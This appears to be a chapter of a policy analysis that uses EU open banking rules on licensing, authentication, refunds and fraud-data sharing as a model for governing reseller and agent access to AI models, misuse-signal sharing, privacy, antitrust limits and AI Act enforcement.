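Even with a fair review of refusals, a provider needs to know who is using its model. EU payment law has dealt with a similar problem since 2018. It requires banks to let other companies, including competitors, read customers' accounts and start payments from them, but those companies must hold a licence. This system, known as open banking, is the closest existing example of an access mandate that includes oversight.

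### How open banking works

Suppose a woman uses a budgeting app that shows her accounts at two banks and can pay her electricity bill. Because the app starts payments, its maker must first have insurance and get full authorisation from a national financial regulator. If the app only showed her accounts, its maker would need insurance and registration instead. The app then identifies itself to each bank with a digital certificate, and the woman approves the connection through the bank's own login. The login uses "strong customer authentication", which combines at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone that only she has.

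The EU is about to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation that keeps the same bargain. Under the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), a bank can't charge for basic access or require a contract, though it can charge for extras. Its interface must offer the account data the woman would see if she logged in herself, and must work at least as well as the one she uses. The bank must treat the app's request like one from her unless it has an objective reason not to, such as a serious suspicion of fraud. In return, the app must always identify itself, and the text bans "screen-scraping", in which software reaches an account without proper identification.

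The regulation isn't law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, and most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

Open banking in Britain, which started from the same EU rules, passed 15 million users in July 2025. But the Council acknowledges in its text that licensed companies in the EU still face many unjustified obstacles, so a legal right and a licence haven't been enough to make every bank cooperate.

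### Liability and fraud figures

If someone uses the app to make a payment the woman didn't authorise, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, and she doesn't have to work out whose system failed. The bank can then recover the money from the app's maker if the maker was at fault, which is one reason the maker needs insurance.

The new regulation extends refunds to some payments that customers approve themselves. If a fraudster poses as a customer's bank and persuades her to transfer money, the bank has 15 business days after she reports the fraud to it and to the police to repay her or explain its refusal. It can refuse only if it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence on her part. She has no such right if the fraudster poses as a relative or a courier.

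Banks and other payment companies report fraud to national authorities twice a year, using common definitions. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023 but still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be compulsory, than for domestic payments. Some of that difference may be because payments abroad are riskier anyway.

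Authentication works less well against fraudsters who persuade the real customer to pay. This manipulation accounted for more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value, and customers bore about 85% of all losses on credit transfers. The EBA (2025) warned that this kind of fraud was rising and would need new defences. The figures cover all payments, so they can't show whether open banking itself increased fraud.

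### What carries over to AI models

| Payment rule | Equivalent for models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Only licensed companies may connect | Registration of resellers and other intermediaries | Yes |
| Strong customer authentication | The same for account changes and new API keys | Partly, because software sends most requests with nobody present |
| The bank refunds first and recovers the money later | The operator of an agent refunds an unauthorised purchase | Only where the harm is a sum of money and the victim is a customer |
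| Regular fraud reports | Regular counts of confirmed misuse | Partly, because companies would first have to agree on what to count |
| Free basic access | Free use of a model | No, because each request costs the provider computing power |

The licence is the most useful part. A public register lets a provider and a regulator check the same facts, so the provider needn't base a refusal on the kind of unverifiable distrust that the Commission rejected in Apple's case. The regulator can also withdraw a licence if a company breaks its conditions.

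Rules that depend on identifying a bad transaction are much harder to copy. The test for an unauthorised payment is fairly simple, namely whether the account holder approved it, and she will usually notice and complain if she didn't. There is no such test for a request to find weaknesses in a network, and if the request leads to an attack, the victim is a stranger who may never learn that a model was involved.

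Misuse reports should therefore start with events that are easier to define, such as stolen keys, accounts opened under false identities and purchases that an agent made without permission. Even these figures would need to be read with caution. After several years of collecting payment data, the EBA and ECB still find misclassified fraud and warn readers not to directly compare figures from different editions of their report.

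Another payment rule would be easy to adopt. The new regulation lets customers set spending limits, and an increase made through an app or by phone takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. A model provider could likewise delay increases to usage limits, which would give the owner of a stolen key some time to notice the theft before the thief could use the key heavily.

### Certification of intermediaries

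A law could require resellers and large application makers to register before they gain a right to model access. They would have to name their owners, keep records that connect each request to a user, and answer urgent questions about misuse within a day. They would also label each request with a code that stayed the same for each user but didn't reveal the user's name. OpenAI's API already has an optional field for such a code.

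The code would solve part of the reseller problem. If a classifier flagged two requests from "user 4821", the model's developer could link them and ask the reseller to investigate that user, without cutting off the reseller's other customers. A cloud platform that hosts the model could do the same when the developer can't see the requests.

A dishonest reseller could defeat this by giving the same user a new code every day. Auditors could catch some cheating by buying access as ordinary customers and checking that their codes stayed the same. The networks of fake accounts that Anthropic found wouldn't register, but once honest resellers had, a provider could more easily justify closing an unregistered account that behaved like a reseller. A criminal who used two applications would still have a different code in each.

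In open banking, the regulator issues the licence and the bank has no veto. Under the Android decision, Google certifies its own competitors or approves the bodies that do. A register for model intermediaries should follow the banking example and use conditions an outsider can test, such as whether a company can produce the records for a given request within 24 hours.

### Identity checks on high-risk customers

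A rule could require identity checks only for customers who resell access, use a model very heavily, or want abilities that the provider restricts because they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These customers would have to prove that their company exists, who controls the account, and what the work is for. Account administrators would have to use strong authentication. Requiring a passport from every user, including those who want help with a spreadsheet, would cost a great deal and prevent little harm.

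These checks would make it harder for a banned customer to return within days under a new name, as the operator of the virology platform did. They would also give investigators someone to contact. They would do much less against stolen keys, front companies or dishonest employees. *Sharing Fraud Intelligence Under the Payment Services Regulation* (Arnal, 2026) describes a similar limit in payments, where a bank can identify the payer correctly and still miss that a fraudster has manipulated her.

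The checks could also make switching harder. A small security company that spends six weeks satisfying one provider may stay with it to avoid starting again with another. An independent body could check the company once and issue a credential that every provider had to accept as proof of identity. Each provider would still decide whether the stated purpose justified the access. A mistake by that body could shut the company out everywhere, though, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

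### Identifiers and records for agents

A shop that receives an order from an agent may want to know which company operates the agent and whether a real customer authorised it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that would help. "Identity binding" connects the agent to a person or company, as a number plate connects a car to its registered owner. A certificate confirms facts such as which tools the agent may use. An agent ID identifies one running copy of the agent and links to its certificates.

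This can work without the shop seeing the customer's name. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit. Giving the customer a different ID at each shop would also make it harder for shops to combine their records into a profile of the customer.

In the gift card fraud, the ID could give the companies the common reference number they need to match their records without a central database of everything people buy. Chan and colleagues also propose ways to undo an agent's actions, which could help if the shop cancelled the card before the thief spent it.

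None of this helps if the agent poses as an ordinary browser. Chan and colleagues note that someone can strip identifying data from content, and that agent IDs are useful only if others recognise them. Operators also have a reason to hide their agents from shops that block them, such as Amazon. Open banking removes that reason by requiring the app to identify itself and the bank to let it in.

### A shared channel for misuse signals

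Providers could find more of the misuse that is spread across several of them if they told each other what they had seen. In the earlier example of a criminal who split 20 requests among four providers, pooling the providers' flags raised the chance of a review from about 9% to 26%.

AI companies already share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and model abilities that could cause serious harm. These categories mostly concern models and attacks. A member can warn others about a new jailbreak without saying who used it. The warning improves everyone's safeguards but doesn't link a customer's accounts at different companies.

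The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, runs a programme called Lantern, through which companies share email addresses, usernames and other account signals that they connect with suspected child abuse. Each company investigates before it acts. Child abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so companies can agree on what to report more easily than they could for hacking or the misuse of biology.

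The Payment Services Regulation would go further and make data sharing compulsory. According to Arnal, payment companies must exchange data when their monitoring duties require it and they have objective reasons to suspect a user of fraud. They can share the suspicious transaction or account and the reasons for the suspicion, but not how a person typically uses their security credentials. They must assess the privacy risks before sharing any data and can keep shared data for up to five years.

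Arnal worries that these precise limits will become outdated, because there is no simple way to add to the list of data when criminals change their methods. This would be a bigger problem for AI, where methods change faster. A law on model misuse could set the purposes and safeguards and let a regulator update the list of signals after consulting data protection authorities.

She also warns that separate national and private schemes might use different formats and standards of suspicion. She recommends connecting them through common rules instead of building one central database. That seems right for AI too, since a central store of suspicions about millions of people would attract thieves.

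### Privacy and wrongful bans

AI companies would need a clear legal basis for sharing personal data about suspected misuse. The GDPR restricts the processing of data on criminal offences, and the payment regulation's permission doesn't cover sharing between model providers.

Companies can limit what they reveal. They could convert email addresses and card numbers into codes with a one-way function and compare only the codes, but anyone with a list of likely addresses could convert them all and look for matches. Private set intersection is safer because it lets two companies find the entries they have in common without seeing each other's full lists. Most alerts shouldn't need the text of a customer's requests.

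A mistaken alert shared among providers could do more damage than a mistaken ban does today. Suppose providers share alerts about 1,000 customers who all use the same five providers, and 90% of the alerts are right. The first provider to act on the alerts bans 100 people wrongly. If the other four copy it automatically, they add 400 wrongful bans and leave 100 innocent people without access to any of the five providers' models. If each of the four reviews the evidence and repeats the mistake in only one case in ten, they add 40 wrongful bans.

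Under the payment regulation, a company can't close an account, or harm someone's chances of opening one, solely because of information from another company that it hasn't assessed itself. A channel for sharing misuse alerts should adopt this rule, set an expiry date for alerts, and require corrections to go to everyone who received a false one. Customers should normally learn why they were banned and be able to appeal. Investigators may need to delay telling them, but not indefinitely.

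Payment companies could also supply information that AI companies lack, because victims of scams complain to their banks. Arnal explains that the regulation requires very large search engines to set up dedicated channels with payment companies or join a shared system. OpenAI should fall under this requirement once it applies, because ChatGPT has been designated a very large search engine. A bank might then be able to report a wave of scam messages that looked harmless when a model wrote them.

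### Antitrust limits

Competition law allows companies to share information about attacks, but the largest laboratories could use a shared channel to coordinate against customers or competitors. If five providers agreed to refuse the same startup, they could face claims of an illegal boycott even if they called the startup a security risk. Each provider should decide for itself which customers to refuse, and the channel should never carry prices, capacity or release plans.

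On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). An agreement to slow development would restrict what customers can buy, whereas a warning about a stolen key wouldn't. But a cautious company lawyer may still advise against sharing anything while such a case is open.

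Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance looks like the better first step for sharing misuse signals. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and similar advice could cover jailbreaks and stolen keys. But guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing. If lawsuits kept companies from sharing, lawmakers could protect a short list of alerts by statute, provided regulators could inspect the log of alerts.

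Providers should handle alerts about distillation separately, because the suspect is often a competitor. They can reasonably share evidence of fake accounts, but they shouldn't use the channel to warn that a laboratory "may be building a rival model", because that would help established providers protect their position.

### The AI Act's duties on misuse

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale risks to areas such as public health and security). These providers must also protect their models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. All providers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must tell companies that build on their models what the models can do and where they fail.

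A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets the deadline for a first report at two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These reports should help after a major attack, but they would miss most of the misuse described in the companies' threat reports. A network of romance scammers may ruin many people without causing a "serious incident" as the Act defines it. The duties on model providers also don't require a reseller to tell the developer about a suspicious user.

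The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

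### Two sets of enforcers

The Commission also enforces the DMA, but through different teams with a different aim. Officials working on access might order a provider to offer a security company an ability that the AI Office was asking the provider to restrict. The Commission may use information collected under the DMA only for the DMA's purposes, so the AI Office can't simply read the evidence from an access case. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI products, and data protection authorities would supervise much of the sharing.

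The DMA High-Level Group counts inconsistent terminology among the most pressing problems. It also notes that the DMA is meant to reduce gaps in information between companies, while the GDPR is meant to limit the processing of personal data. The group favors closer cooperation but only suggested that regulators explore how to achieve it. The DMA gives seats in the group to regulators of competition, data protection, consumer affairs, telecoms and media, but not to the bodies the AI Act created. However, the Commission, which runs the AI Office, chairs the group.

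A 2023 Court of Justice judgment about Meta offers a better starting point. Germany's competition authority had considered whether Meta was complying with the GDPR, which data protection authorities enforce. The Court allowed this but required the competition authority to consult the data protection authorities and not contradict their decisions. An access law could apply the same idea to safety. Before ordering a provider to give others access to a restricted capability, the DMA team would have to ask the AI Office for an opinion, which the AI Office would have perhaps four weeks to give. The law would need to let the two teams share the evidence with each other.

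### One workable package

These measures work best together, with the strictest reserved for the most dangerous abilities. Suppose a small company sells an application that several thousand lawyers use, and later adds a tool that tests clients' networks for weaknesses.

For the legal application, the company would join the register, give the provider a stable code for each user and name someone to handle urgent questions. In return, it could demand equal treatment from the provider. To sell the network-testing tool, it would first have to pass an independent identity check and show how it screened its clients. If its software placed orders or changed files on a large platform, the company would identify its agents and keep a log, and the platform would have to give those agents access.

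If the provider saw one of the company's clients attacking a hospital, it could block that client at once and alert other providers, which would decide for themselves how to respond. An independent reviewer would check the block if the client appealed. Twice a year, providers would report how many accounts they had banned for each defined type of misuse, how many alerts they had sent and how many of those alerts were wrong.

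The package would still miss people who run open-weight models themselves, and it would catch few criminals who needed only one or two ordinary-looking answers. It would mainly help by restoring some of the links between requests, accounts and people that are lost when users reach a model through another company.

Small companies would pay proportionately more to comply. Suppose registration and an annual audit cost €30,000, insurance €10,000 and half an employee's time €50,000. The total of €90,000 would be 18% of revenue for a startup with sales of €500,000, but less than 0.2% for a company with sales of €50 million. Delay could matter just as much. EU regulators have three months to decide on a complete application for a payment licence, and a competing product could overtake a startup's in that time.

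A lighter tier would reduce these costs. The developer of a small application without restricted abilities could register online, use logging software from its provider, and skip the audit and the insurance. If this cost €5,000, that would be 1% of the startup's revenue. The startup could begin selling immediately and move to the full tier when it grew, resold access or wanted a restricted ability.

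New model developers would also have costs, since someone has to review incoming alerts and answer appeals. Fees for the channel should depend on each member's revenue, and the large laboratories shouldn't decide who can join. But every member needs good enough security to keep alerts from leaking to the people they describe, and a very small developer might have to pay an outside company to handle its alerts.

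Criminals would look for companies in the lighter tier because those companies would face the fewest checks. Keeping restricted abilities out of that tier would limit what criminals could do in hacking or biology, but it wouldn't stop them from writing scam messages, which require no restricted abilities.
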